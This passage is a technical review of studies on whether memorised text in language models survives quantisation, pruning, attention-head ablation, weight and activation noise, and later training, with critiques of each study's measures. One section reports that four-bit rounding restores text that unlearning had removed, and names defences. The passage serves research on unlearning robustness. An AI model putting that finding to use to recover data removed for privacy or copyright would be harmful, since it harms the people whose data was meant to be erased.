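Q(w) = Δ × round(w/Δ), with Δ = (largest absolute weight in the block) / (2ᴺ⁻¹ − 1)

N is the number of bits, and Δ is the spacing between the rounded values. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.7. With four bits, Δ is 0.7/7 = 0.1, so a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2, and no weight can move by more than 0.05. With eight bits, Δ is 0.7/127 = 0.0055, and no weight can move by more than 0.003. For a given Δ, the size of the change depends only on where a weight lies between two multiples of Δ.

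Rounding to four bits uses a step about 18 times as large as rounding to eight bits. If rounding errors behave like random noise, their variance is about 330 times as large, and the average effect of curvature on the loss grows with the variance. This helps explain why eight-bit models behave almost like the originals, while four-bit models often do not.

Two common four-bit formats, NF4 and FP4, space their levels unevenly. GPTQ and AWQ are more elaborate methods that use a sample of text to keep the error small.

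### Recitation at four bits

Sasi (2026), in *Bits and Memories*, tested three Pythia models trained on a deduplicated corpus. For each model, Sasi sampled 64-token passages from the public list of those it had memorised, prompted it with the first 32 tokens and checked whether it produced the other 32 exactly. Sasi repeated this at several levels of precision and measured perplexity on ordinary text each time. The comparison uses three quantities:

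m = (share of passages recited after rounding) / (share recited before)

c = (perplexity before) / (perplexity after)

s = ln m / ln c

Sasi calls s the selectivity. A value above 1 is meant to show that memorisation declines faster than general capability.

| Model | Format | Passages recited | Perplexity | m | c | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 32-bit | 75.6% | 12.27 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 160M | NF4 | 29.4% | 17.33 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 2.7 |
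| 410M | 32-bit | 83.4% | 8.88 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 410M | NF4 | 22.8% | 15.35 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 2.4 |
| 1B | 16-bit | 83.0% | 7.58 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 1B | 8-bit | 82.6% | 7.60 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 1.5 |
| 1B | NF4 | 59.6% | 7.90 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 8.0 |
| 1B | 4-bit round-to-nearest | 49.8% | 8.32 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 5.4 |

Selectivity was above 1 in every quantised model. With NF4, the largest model kept 96% of its capability by this measure and still recited 72% of the passages it had recited before. Sasi concludes that nobody should rely on quantisation to remove private or copyrighted text, and the figures support this.

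These results do not support the further claim that more memorised text survives as models grow. Under NF4, the surviving share falls from 0.39 to 0.27, then rises to 0.72. Under FP4, it follows the same pattern (0.23, 0.16 and 0.55). Capability also follows this pattern, because the 410-million-parameter model suffered the most damage of every kind. Three models that differ this much in how well they tolerate rounding cannot establish a trend with size.

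### Does selectivity show that memories are fragile?

Sasi suggests that verbatim memories depend on finely tuned weights, while general capability is spread more redundantly. But selectivity compares exact matches over 32 tokens, where small errors compound, with perplexity, which averages over single tokens. The largest model kept 72% of its verbatim memories under NF4, about what 99% accuracy per token would give (0.99³² ≈ 0.72). A 1% error rate per token is not out of proportion to a 4% rise in perplexity.

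If the chance of getting each token right fell by the same factor as c, selectivity would be 32, four times Sasi's highest value. The right neutral value is not 32, because accuracy and perplexity are different quantities, but there is no reason to expect it to be 1. Even a harmless change can give a high selectivity. When Sasi stored the 410-million-parameter model with 16 bits instead of 32, it recited 1.4% fewer passages and its perplexity rose by only 0.1%, which gives a selectivity of more than 9.

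The choice of passages also biases the result, because the list contains only passages that the original model recites. Rounding can therefore remove passages from the count but never add any. Suppose 100 passages are borderline and the original model recites 50 of them. If rounding reverses the outcome for half of each group, the rounded model recites 25 of the original 50 and 25 of the others. The total is still 50, but a test on only the original 50 would show a loss of half. Some of Sasi's passages were probably borderline, since even the unrounded models recited only 76–83% of them. Eichin and colleagues saw a similar shortfall from tiny numerical differences between computers.

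Sasi's partial-match figures show that some of the damage goes well beyond an occasional wrong token. In the 410-million-parameter model, the average number of correct tokens before the first error fell from about 28 to about 12 under NF4. Since the model still recited 22.8% of the passages in full, its first error in the rest must have come after about six tokens on average. But its perplexity also rose by 73%, so NF4 may have harmed its recitation no more than its other abilities. Sasi does not give partial-match figures for the largest model, where selectivity is highest.

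A fair control would apply the same test to text that the model has not memorised. For example, the original model could generate greedy continuations of new prompts, which it would reproduce exactly if run again. The control would then measure how many of these continuations the rounded model also reproduces exactly.

The memorised and other passages should also match in how confident the model is. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* reports that Pythia-2.8B's top token leads the runner-up in raw score by an average of 8.79 for memorised passages and 2.01 for others. A lead of 8.79 makes the top token about 6,600 times as probable as the runner-up, and a lead of 2.01 only about 7 times. If memorised passages broke more often than equally confident continuations, that would be good evidence that they are more fragile. One could also use the Hubble models to compare how much rounding raises the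 loss on passages randomly assigned different numbers of copies.

### Facts and passages under rounding

*Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested factual recall with 9,696 questions based on relations collected by Hernandez and colleagues. Rounding the weights to four bits with a standard library reduced accuracy from 63.3% to 60.7% in Qwen2.5-7B, from 73.1% to 70.3% in Qwen2.5-14B and from 77.6% to 72.2% in Llama3-8B. The models kept 93–96% of their original scores, well above the 72% of passages that survived in Sasi's largest model, but the answers were much shorter than those passages.

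This rounding affected some facts more than others. Both Qwen models still named every capital correctly, but their accuracy on people's mothers fell from 39% to 32% in the smaller model and from 59% to 49% in the larger. Accuracy tended to fall more on relations that a model knew less well before rounding. A GPTQ version of the larger Qwen model had an overall accuracy of only 25.2%. It named 1% of the mothers but still named 79% of the capitals.

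In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared verbatim and factual memorisation within the same models. They used 7-billion-parameter models fine-tuned on BBC news articles or on the *Harry Potter* books, and scored both kinds of recall by overlap with the correct text, which is less strict than exact matching. They also tested models fine-tuned without those texts. In the table, "advantage kept" is the share of the gap in recall between models fine-tuned with and without the texts that remains after rounding to four bits.

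| Material and test | Trained on it | Not trained on it | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, verbatim | 58.4 → 34.2 | 20.8 → 18.5 | 42% |
| News, facts | 63.9 → 54.4 | 33.1 → 36.0 | 60% |
| Books, verbatim | 99.8 → 85.3 | 14.3 → 13.6 | 84% |
| Books, facts | 59.4 → 36.8 | 28.9 → 24.1 | 42% |

Verbatim recall was more fragile than recall of facts for the news articles, but more durable for the books. The model had learned the books almost perfectly, so durability may depend more on how well a model has learned something than on whether it is a passage or a fact.

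Rounding the weights also harms some general abilities more than others. *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reasoning depends most on numerical precision, possibly because errors accumulate over many steps.

### Deleting the smallest weights

Pruning sets some weights to zero. In *Pruning as a Defense*, Gupta, Waghela and colleagues (2025) removed the smallest weights from five Pythia models and tested them on 5,000 training passages. They pruned larger models more heavily, from 10–15% of the weights in the smallest model to 35–45% in the largest, 12-billion-parameter model. The table shows averages for the largest model.

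| Where they pruned | Passages recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.2% | 7.42 |
| All linear layers, with one cutoff for all | 1.4% | 8.20 |
| Attention layers only | 0.8% | 10.79 |
| First quarter of the layers | 1.2% | 8.79 |
| Last quarter of the layers | 1.0% | 8.33 |

Pruning the attention layers reduced recitation most but also did the most general damage, so this result is weak evidence that these layers hold the memorised text. Pruning the last quarter gave a better trade-off between the two effects. Pruning all linear layers with one cutoff gives selectivities of 9.5, 3.4, 15.3, 7.6 and 4.5 by Sasi's formula, from the smallest model to the largest. All are above 1, but they show no trend with model size.

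The data have several problems. The smallest model recited only about 33 of the 5,000 passages before this pruning and six after it. The appendix reports a recitation rate for the unpruned 410-million-parameter model of about 1.5% in one set of results and 0.5% in another. The rates also barely change between 50 and 500 tokens of context, although Carlini and colleagues found that context length had a strong effect. Gupta and colleagues did not remove random weights for comparison, so the experiment cannot show whether it matters which weights are removed.

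Recall of facts is best compared with answering questions from a source text. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) pruned models with up to 33 billion parameters and measured how many weights they could remove before accuracy fell by 5% of its original value. On TriviaQA, they could remove 30% when the model had to answer from memory and 50% when it had a source text. They could remove 60% when the model had to learn a simple classification rule from examples in the prompt. The curvature edit of OLMo-2 likewise damaged recall of facts more than reading.

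### Switching off attention heads

*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* does include a random comparison. The researchers gave each attention head an on/off switch and trained only the switches, to turn off as many heads as possible without raising the loss on Wikipedia text. Switching off a head has the same effect as setting its output weights to zero. The table gives the number of passages each model recited when prompted with 32 tokens and tested on the next 32.

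| Model | Heads kept | Passages recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL, intact | 1,200 | 5,540 | 10.08 |
| GPT-2-XL, chosen heads off | 471 | 473 | 9.16 |
| GPT-2-XL, random heads off | 471 | 330 | 146.82 |
| Pythia-2.8B, intact | 1,024 | 20,000 | 7.56 |
| Pythia-2.8B, chosen heads off | 628 | 2,875 | 7.32 |
| Pythia-2.8B, random heads off | 628 | 4,326 | 18.30 |
| Pythia-6.9B, intact | 1,024 | 20,000 | 6.90 |
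| Pythia-6.9B, chosen heads off | 650 | 3,500 | 6.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, random heads off | 650 | 4,751 | 17.20 |

Recitation collapsed whether the heads were chosen deliberately or at random. The choice mainly affected whether the model could still predict Wikipedia text. Reciting a passage seems to require many heads working together, including many that the model does not need for predicting ordinary Wikipedia text.

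The low perplexities deserve some caution, because the researchers measured them on a different part of the same benchmark they used to choose the heads. Perplexity improved in all three models, which suggests that the switches adapted the models to that kind of text. A second set of switches, trained on passages from fiction, turned off fewer heads and suppressed less memorised text, but the researchers tested each set only on its own benchmark. They also report identical counts for random removal in GPT-2-XL with 471 and with 642 heads left, which is probably a copying error.

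Length alone does not explain the losses. GPT-2-XL kept 6% of its passages when the prompt and continuation were each 16 tokens long, 9% at 32 tokens and 23% at 50. A longer continuation gives more chances for error, but the longer prompt apparently more than offset this.

The researchers also found that switching off the chosen heads in Pythia-2.8B cut the top token's average lead on memorised passages from 8.79 to 3.60, while on other text it fell only from 2.01 to 1.86. The larger drop may not mean that the lead shrank at each memorised token, because they averaged it over text that the model generated. Once a model departs from a passage, it writes ordinary text, where its lead is small anyway. The average could fall to 3.60 if the model stayed on the passage for only a quarter of the tokens, even with its lead there unchanged. Measuring the lead while feeding the model the true passage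 would avoid this problem.

### Adding random noise to the weights

The most thorough study of random weight damage is by Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*. They damaged eight models in seven ways, including adding Gaussian noise to the weights, setting random weights to zero, pruning and quantisation. They then tested the models on 16 tasks and fitted the results to the formula

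share of ability left = exp(−n × h)

Here h is the strength of the damage, which is the same for every task, and n is the task's fragility. They measured ability relative to guessing so that lucky guesses would not make multiple-choice tests look durable.

Within a model, the short-answer tasks failed in nearly the same order under different kinds of random damage (median correlation 0.90), and pruning and quantisation gave a similar order (0.875). The best predictor of a task's fragility was its margin in the intact model, which is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong answer. Fragility fell roughly with the square of the margin, so a task with twice the margin was about a quarter as fragile.

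The order in which tasks failed did not separate facts from skills. Recall of the capitals of well-known countries had some of the largest margins and lasted longest, while general-knowledge exam questions failed sooner than the average task. Arithmetic became more fragile with each number added to the sum.

Among the capitals that a model knew, those that appeared more often with their country in a large training corpus could still be recalled after more damage to the weights (a median correlation of 0.42). For codes that the model only had to look up in the prompt, the frequency of the answer made almost no difference. The comparison among capitals is better evidence that rare facts are fragile than the comparison between relations in OLMo-2, because it stays within one relation.

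The answer format had an even larger effect. Compared with choosing from a list, fragility was typically 1.5 times as high when the model had to write the answer, 2.5 times as high when it had to put the answer in a JSON template, and 8 times as high when a template required it to write the answer twice. A model that keeps 90% of its ability when choosing from a list would keep 85% when writing the answer, 77% when using the JSON template, and 43% when writing the answer twice. In most errors in the last format, the model broke the template, and 79% of those outputs still contained the right answer.

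Wang and Bagci suggest that earlier studies disagreed about what compression damages first partly because they differed in format and scoring. Those differences are a weaker objection to Jin and colleagues' comparison on TriviaQA, where the model had to write its answer both with and without a source text.

These results do not show whether recited passages are fragile, because Wang and Bagci did not test any and the order of tasks was less consistent for long answers. Their finding that memorised tokens have unusually large margins suggests that recitation is robust, but a recited passage has to be exact over a long stretch, which could make it fragile.

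In *Agent Verifiers in Counterfactual Analysis*, Murugaboopathy, Alam and colleagues (2026) added noise to weights that held a known memory. They trained a small adapter with 2,048 weights for Pythia-70M on texts that included one record giving an invented person's year of death as 2031, and a second adapter on the same texts with the year changed to 2041. After adding Gaussian noise to the adapters, they used a probe on the hidden states to tell which year the model had learned. At the lowest noise level, the probe was right 92.8% of the time, although the loss on other text had already risen from 5.52 to 12.20 nats per token.

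They conclude that noise destroys fluency well before it erases the memory. But a loss of 12.20 is worse than the loss of about 10.8 from guessing at random among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens, so the model could hardly have stated the year. The probe was also right 90.7% of the time when the model read an unrelated biography, so it may have detected the adapter rather than recall of the fact.

This could happen because the noise was spread over 2,048 directions. At the lowest noise level, the two adapters were 8 standard deviations apart along the direction the probe used. The noise moved each adapter by about 45 standard deviations in total, but by only about one along that direction. Random noise is therefore an inefficient way to erase a single record, even when it ruins the model.

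### When rounding brings content back

Rounding can also restore content that a model appeared to have forgotten. Zhang and colleagues applied several unlearning methods to their fine-tuned models, and one method cut the verbatim score on the *Harry Potter* books from 99.8 to 13.0. Rounding that model to four bits raised the score to 75.6, while rounding it to eight bits gave 12.4. Across the methods that also tried to protect other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before four-bit rounding and 83% after.

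The model that had never trained on the books scored 14.3 before rounding and 13.6 after, so rounding does not create this text. Rounding seems to undo the unlearning as a whole. The same unlearning method had also reduced the score for related knowledge, which the model was supposed to keep, from 66.9 to 33.7. Rounding raised that score to 51.3, close to the original model's score of 50.5 after rounding.

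Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to the small size of the update. Unlearning methods change the weights as little as possible to avoid general damage, so most weights round to the same value as they did before unlearning. With the step of 0.1 from the earlier example, a weight that unlearning moves from 0.234 to 0.228 still rounds to 0.2. *QUAIL* (2026) calls this "bucket collapse". With eight bits, the step is 0.0055, so the two weights round to different values.

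This explanation is incomplete, because some weights lie close to a boundary between two rounded values. A shift of 0.006 takes about 6% of the weights across a boundary, and each of those moves by the full step of 0.1, so the average shift across many weights is still 0.006. Rounding replaces many small changes with a few large ones, and something else must explain why the large changes no longer suppress the text.

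In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue that unlearning holds only in a narrow region around the new weights. When they moved the weights along two random directions, the loss on the text to be forgotten changed much faster than the loss on other text. They then simulated rounding on the most sensitive weights during unlearning, so that training would favour weights that tolerate rounding. With this change, the verbatim score on the books after four-bit rounding was 6.2 instead of 75.6. The score for knowledge the model was meant to keep was 32.2, about the same as after ordinary unlearning without rounding.

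Adding random noise of the same size as the rounding error could distinguish between the two explanations. The noise should also bring the text back if the narrow region is the cause, but not if the text returns only because most weights round to their old values.

Under either explanation, the content was still in the weights after unlearning, and rounding disrupted the unlearning update more than it disrupted the content. The original model scored 85.3 on the books with only four bits per weight, so most of that text does not depend on fine adjustments to the weights. This differs from Sasi's picture of finely tuned memories, but Zhang and colleagues' model had learned the books almost perfectly through fine-tuning, whereas Sasi's passages came from pretraining on a deduplicated corpus.

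As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues made larger updates to the parts of the network most relevant to the unwanted text. This kept the verbatim score on the books at 16.4 after rounding, but the score for knowledge the model was meant to retain fell to 35.5.

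## Noise in the prompt and in the activations

Many tests of fragile memorisation leave the weights unchanged. Researchers change some words of the prompt, or add noise to the hidden states while the model runs, and check whether the model still recites the passage. Except in special cases, the results are not evidence of how firmly the weights hold the text.

### When a weight change is an activation change

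For a single linear layer, the link is exact. The layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, and if W changes by ΔW, the output becomes

(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx

For a given input x, changing a layer's weights by ΔW is the same as adding ΔWx to its output. Conversely, the weight change ΔW = δxᵀ/|x|² produces any chosen shift δ in the output.

The equivalence holds only for a single input. Activation noise is usually drawn afresh for every token, whereas a weight change is the same for all of them. Suppose every weight in a layer receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. For the input (3, 4), which has length 5, each output number shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05, as it could under activation noise. The input (4, 3) points in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.96, so its shift has a correlation of 0.96 with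 the first. The two shifts are unrelated only if the second input is at right angles to the first, as (−4, 3) is.

An attention head that averages 32 tokens shrinks independent noise by a factor of √32, or about 5.7, but it doesn't reduce a shift that all 32 tokens share. Weight noise can cause such a shift, so a model could tolerate activation noise well and still perform badly under weight noise that is equally large at each token. Weight noise also tends to affect every layer, including any that would otherwise correct the error.

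Changing the prompt is further still from changing the weights, because it alters only what enters the first layer.

### Noise in the residual stream

Chen and colleagues added noise of up to half the typical size of the activations at the first layer of their 20 models. At the maximum, a hidden state of typical length has a cosine similarity of about 0.89 with its clean version.

Chen and colleagues compared the outputs of the attention heads with and without noise. The similarity between the two fell in the early layers and partly recovered in later ones, but it recovered less for memorised passages. In the MLP layers, the noisy outputs for memorised passages started closer to the clean outputs than those for other text did, but ended further away. They attribute the recovery to error correction, and the weaker recovery on memorised passages to more sensitive pathways.

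Similarity can also recover without any correction, because later layers add to the residual stream and dilute the noise. Suppose that after the first layer the clean stream has length 10 and the noise has length 5, at right angles to it. If later layers add the same vector of length 30 in both runs, at right angles to both the clean stream and the noise, similarity rises from 0.89 to 0.99 although all the noise is still there. Dilution might also explain why the OpenLLaMA family was more robust than StarCoder and Pythia. OpenLLaMA has the smallest values in the residual stream, while StarCoder and Pythia have large values and so received more noise in absolute terms. If later layers add vectors of similar size in all these models, they dilute OpenLLaMA's noise the most.

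The kind of text mattered as well. Chen and colleagues sorted the passages that each model still recited, and the share of "structural" text, such as code, rose with the noise in some models:

| Model | No noise | Noise 0.3 | Noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 74.3% | 79.6% | 91.1% |
| OLMo1-7B | 49.7% | 86.6% | 91.3% |
| OLMo3-32B | 44.4% | 44.5% | 44.6% |

In the first two models, recitation of prose failed sooner than recitation of structural text. Code is often repetitive, so a model may guess some of it from a noisy version of the opening. The categories are rough, though, since "structural" includes emails and parliamentary debates for Pythia.

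A model may still recite a memorised passage just as reliably when its hidden states recover less from noise. At least in the Pythia model where researchers measured it, the top token has a much larger lead on memorised passages than on other text, so a hidden state can move further before the output changes.

### Feature-specific error correction

Theory suggests that a network should correct some of the noise in its activations. To compute with features in superposition, it has to suppress the faint signals that each active feature produces along the directions of other features, while preserving the signals from features that are actually active. It should therefore respond more strongly to a change in its activations along one feature's direction than to an equally large change along a mixture of several.

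Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this prediction in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They took the hidden state of the last token in a five-token prompt, usually at layer 2, and rotated it towards a chosen direction without changing its length. They then measured how far the hidden state moved at the second-to-last layer. Small rotations had almost no effect, but beyond a certain angle the effect grew quickly. They compared this angle for single directions and for mixtures of two.

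They obtained candidate features in several ways, for example by subtracting the average hidden state on sentences like "She ran home" from the average on sentences like "He ran home". They modelled the response as a function of

w₁|v₁|ᵖ + w₂|v₂|ᵖ

where v₁ and v₂ are the parts of the push along the two directions, and w₁ and w₂ are the model's sensitivities to them. If p is 2 and the sensitivities are equal, only the total length of the push matters. If p is greater than 2, a mixture has less effect than a push of the same length along one direction.

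In Gemma-2-9B, the median p was 2.30 for directions found by contrasting sentences, 2.19 for the most active SAE features and 2.02 for random directions. Contrasting sentences also gave values above 2 in five other models. The effect is small. An even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long as a perturbation along either one to have the same effect, which is only about 5% longer at p = 2.3. The true p may be higher, because the candidate directions are approximate. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the real features, but between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions that had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with them.

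Dilution can't produce this result, because it treats all directions alike. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim consider another explanation, that normal hidden states may lie on a lower-dimensional surface and later layers may move states that depart slightly from it back onto it. They also report, from preliminary work, that searching for directions with a high p finds some that do not behave like features.

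They did not test memorised passages. One could repeat the experiment on memorised and ordinary text that the model predicts with equal confidence. If the response began to rise sharply at smaller angles on memorised passages, that would support Chen and colleagues' explanation over dilution.

### The floor effect

*Beyond Frequency* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the prompts given to Pythia-12B were disturbed, memorised samples lost 0.6 of their score and other samples lost 0.01. The score is the share of two-token sequences in the true continuation that also occur in the model's output. A sample counted as memorised if it scored above 0.5.

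These figures come from prompts in which 30 of the 32 tokens were replaced with random ones. Two tokens are rarely enough to identify a passage, so the result is little evidence of how small disturbances affect recitation. The other samples also started with low scores, which could not fall far. If one passage's score falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and another's from 0.015 to 0.005, the losses are 0.6 and 0.01, yet both passages keep a third of their score. Because of this floor effect, a passage that the model never recited looks robust under any disturbance, since its score cannot fall.

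The paper is also inconsistent about which samples are fragile. In its results, 79% of memorised samples have low redundancy, meaning that few of their tokens can be predicted from the rest. The scores of these samples fall about twice as far as those of high-redundancy samples (0.16 v. 0.08 with 16 tokens disturbed). But according to the abstract, "more redundant content becomes both more memorable and more fragile".

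The formula for redundancy may be the source of the confusion. The paper gives it as

1 − (1/log₂|V|) Σ p log₂ p

where p is a token's share of the passage and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The logarithms are negative, so this quantity rises as the tokens become more varied, which is the opposite of redundancy. It also can't exceed 2, yet the reported averages are between 4.0 and 4.45. Those values look like entropies in bits. A 32-token prompt has an entropy of 5 bits if every token is different and 4 bits if it uses 16 tokens twice each. If the reported values are entropies, the "low-redundancy" samples are really the repetitive ones and the abstract's claim is right. In either case, the group with most of the memorised samples probably started with higher scores, so the floor effect could account for much of the twofold difference.

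### Comparing each passage with the model's own output

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) found that replacing one token in the prompt changed memorised continuations less, on average, than non-memorised ones. They replaced one token at a time in 50-token prompts for GPT-Neo 125M and counted how many of the next 50 tokens matched the original continuation before the first difference.

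The other passages had at most ten correct tokens before the first error, so they could not have lost more than the memorised ones if measured against the true text. Stoehr and colleagues apparently compared each continuation with what the model had written before the change, so every passage starts with a full score of 50 and there is no floor effect. The rounding experiments on Pythia had no such control.

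Recitation can be robust to most changes in a prompt but very sensitive to a few, including changes to a single word. In one memorised passage, replacing the word "email" cut the match by 45 tokens, although the word came about 20 tokens before the continuation.

Measuring the loss also avoids the floor, but it creates a similar problem at the other end of the scale. *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports an average loss of 1.26 on memorised passages rewritten with synonyms and 1.7 on other passages rewritten the same way. The memorised passages still had a lower loss, though they may simply be easier to predict. But a recited passage starts with a loss near zero, which leaves more room for it to rise, so comparing only the increases would make memorised text look fragile again.

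### Sensitivity as a test for memorisation

Some researchers assume that memorised answers are fragile and use fragility to detect them. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to eight code models and 19 benchmarks. They paraphrased the instructions or renamed variables in five increasingly strong steps and defined sensitivity as the largest drop in performance between one step and the next.

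StarCoder's sensitivity was about 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems, and much lower on the other code-generation benchmarks. Its training data included APPS, which seems to support the method. But the researchers say the training data also included CodeContest, another of those benchmarks, where StarCoder's sensitivity did not stand out.

Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that a model may also be sensitive because it lacks the knowledge to solve a reworded problem. Low sensitivity is just as ambiguous. Every model had a sensitivity below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a collection of security patches that others suspected had leaked into training data. Djiré and colleagues take this as a sign of generalisation, but they also suggest that heavy duplication could teach a model to tolerate small changes around a memorised example. A model that fails the original problem will also have low sensitivity,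 because its performance has little room to fall. Given Stoehr and colleagues' result, sensitivity to the prompt is not a reliable test for memorisation.

### A passage's position in the context

A prompt that contains only correct words can still fail to make a model reproduce a memorised text. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on web text mixed with excerpts from old books, and controlled how often each excerpt appeared. Each excerpt filled the model's context window of 8,192 tokens. Given the first 50 tokens, the largest model reproduced the next 8,000 exactly for 248 of the excerpts that appeared 128 times in training.

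Recall dropped sharply when the prompt skipped the start of the excerpt, even by only 50 to 128 tokens. Longer prompts reduced this drop but did not eliminate it. When the prompt began at the start, longer prompts reduced recall in the smaller models, so Carlini and colleagues' finding that longer prompts extract more text does not always hold. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models use the earliest tokens as an anchor for retrieval. Masking the special marker that opens a document made almost no difference to recall from the start in the smallest model, so the marker isn't essential.

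They then trained new models in which unrelated book text replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each excerpt, so the repeated part always came late in the context. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter models, prompted with the first 500 tokens of the repeated part. Overlap is ROUGE-L, the length of the longest sequence of tokens that the output shares with the true text in the same order, divided by the length of the true text. Unrelated passages score about 0.18.

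| Copies in training | Overlap, early | Perplexity, early | Overlap, late | Perplexity, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.185 | 16.1 | 0.176 | 82.2 |
| 8 | 0.191 | 3.4 | 0.179 | 12.8 |
| 64 | 0.888 | 1.02 | 0.184 | 3.7 |
| 128 | 0.965 | 1.01 | 0.181 | 3.6 |

Excerpts repeated 128 times late in the context showed no memorisation when measured by overlap, but perplexity on their true continuation was 3.6, compared with 82.2 for excerpts that appeared once. Measured by perplexity, 128 late copies led to about as much memorisation as eight early ones. Placing a text late in the context therefore makes it much harder to extract with an ordinary prompt, but does not stop the model from storing information about it.

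### Adjusting memorisation during training

Memorised passages may differ from other passages in ways besides being memorised, which complicates comparisons between them. In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) instead compare several copies of a model trained on the same data, changing only the strength of an extra loss term that rewards very confident predictions. On most of their tests, stronger settings improved accuracy on examples seen in training and hardly changed it on unseen ones.

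Zhang and Emami also checked whether more memorisation made GPT-2 Small less robust to disturbed inputs, using SWAG, a four-choice test. They call the result inconclusive. Accuracy was 28–31% on both clean and disturbed questions, where guessing gives 25%, so it had little room to fall. It is also doubtful that the stronger settings increased memorisation of SWAG. The gap in perplexity between unseen and seen questions shrank from 5.70 to 0.58. They interpret a smaller gap as stronger memorisation, but memorising the seen questions would normally widen it.

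The design would suit a study of weight damage. One could add the same noise to the weights of each copy of the model and compare the copies' losses on one fixed set of passages. The copies would differ only in how strongly training had pushed them to memorise those passages.

### From noisy activations to damaged weights

The activation experiments support the prediction that later layers should reduce the effect of damage confined to an early layer, if the resulting shift is small at every token. This prediction does not extend to damage in every layer, such as rounding, because few or no layers remain to correct errors in the last ones.

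Whether memorised text is more fragile than other text when the weights change is an open question. Chen and colleagues' hidden states suggest that it is, while the outputs in Stoehr and colleagues' prompt experiment suggest the opposite, but neither result comes from changing the weights. To test whether activation noise is a fair substitute for weight noise, one could add noise to the weights of one layer and record the shift ΔWx at every token, then restore the weights and add fresh noise of the same size to that layer's output. Any consistent difference in loss would come from weight noise shifting similar tokens together.

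Xu and colleagues' models failed, when the prompt began in the wrong place, to recite text that was still in their weights. A damaged model that fails to recite a text from one opening might also succeed from another, so anyone testing for erasure should try several openings and measure the loss on the true text.

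## Which memories later training overwrites, and where they sit

Rounding, pruning and random noise change a model's weights without regard to what it has learned. Ordinary training also changes them, in many thousands of small steps, each meant to lower the loss on the latest batch of text. A passage that a model saw only early in training and still recites at the end has survived the later steps. Eichin and colleagues studied why some passages survive after a few appearances while others need many, and which weights are involved.

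### How one update changes the loss on a passage

Their method splits the effect of an update into three factors:

change in loss = −‖Φ‖ × ‖u‖ × cos(Φ, u)

Here u is the update, the amount that training subtracts from the weights, and ‖u‖ is its size. Φ is the gradient of the passage's loss, averaged over the path from the old weights to the new ones, and its length, ‖Φ‖, is the passage's sensitivity. The cosine, called the alignment, is 1 if the update points in the best direction for the passage, 0 if it has no effect on the passage, and −1 if it points in the worst direction.

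Averaging the gradient makes the formula exact, whereas the earlier approximation from slope and curvature holds only for small steps. In the example with two weights, moving the second weight by 0.1 raised the slope of the passage's loss from 0.5 to 8.5, so the slope averaged 4.5. The sensitivity is therefore 4.5. With a size of 0.1 and an alignment of −1, the loss rises by 0.45, as before.

An update is the sum of contributions from each text in the batch and from weight decay, so the formula also applies to each contribution separately. Suppose a passage has a sensitivity of 5, and when it appears in a batch, its contribution has size 0.02 and alignment 0.35. Its loss falls by 5 × 0.02 × 0.35 = 0.035. If later updates from other text have the same size but an alignment of −0.01, each raises the loss by 0.001, so 35 of them undo the gain if the sensitivity stays the same. If their alignment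 were exactly zero, the gain would last through any number of updates.

### Recited and recollected passages

Eichin and colleagues applied the method to six Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model they took 32 recited passages, 32 recollected ones, and two control groups of 32 passages each that the final model cannot recite. They left out code and repetitive text. The table gives approximate values for the 1-billion-parameter model in later training.

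| Passages | Copies in training | Alignment with their own updates | Alignment with updates from other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recited | more than 5 | 0.3 to 0.4 | negative |
| Recollected | up to 5 | 0.25 | near 0 |
| Control, duplicated | more than 5 | 0.18 | near 0 |
| Control, rare | up to 5 | 0.18 | near 0 |

Both kinds of memorised passage, recited and recollected, gained more from their own appearances than the controls did, but other text affected them differently. For recited passages, alignment with other text turned negative by step 256 and kept falling until the end of training. Weight decay also worked against them, and they had the highest sensitivity of the four groups. Eichin and colleagues conclude that other data constantly overwrite recited passages, which therefore need repetition, while recollected passages lie in directions that other updates barely affect.

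These updates are simulated, because Pythia's public checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) do not include the state of the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into updates. At each of 33 checkpoints, the researchers built one update from about two million tokens taken from the end of the training data, and added the chosen passages to see what effect their appearance would have. The simulation leaves out the running average of earlier batches, which supplies most of each update in real training. This omission may mainly affect timing, because the average spreads each batch's effect over later steps. But the researchers infer forgetting from the direction of the simulated updates, and did not follow any passage from its real appearances to the point where the model lost it.

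### Why the alignments differ

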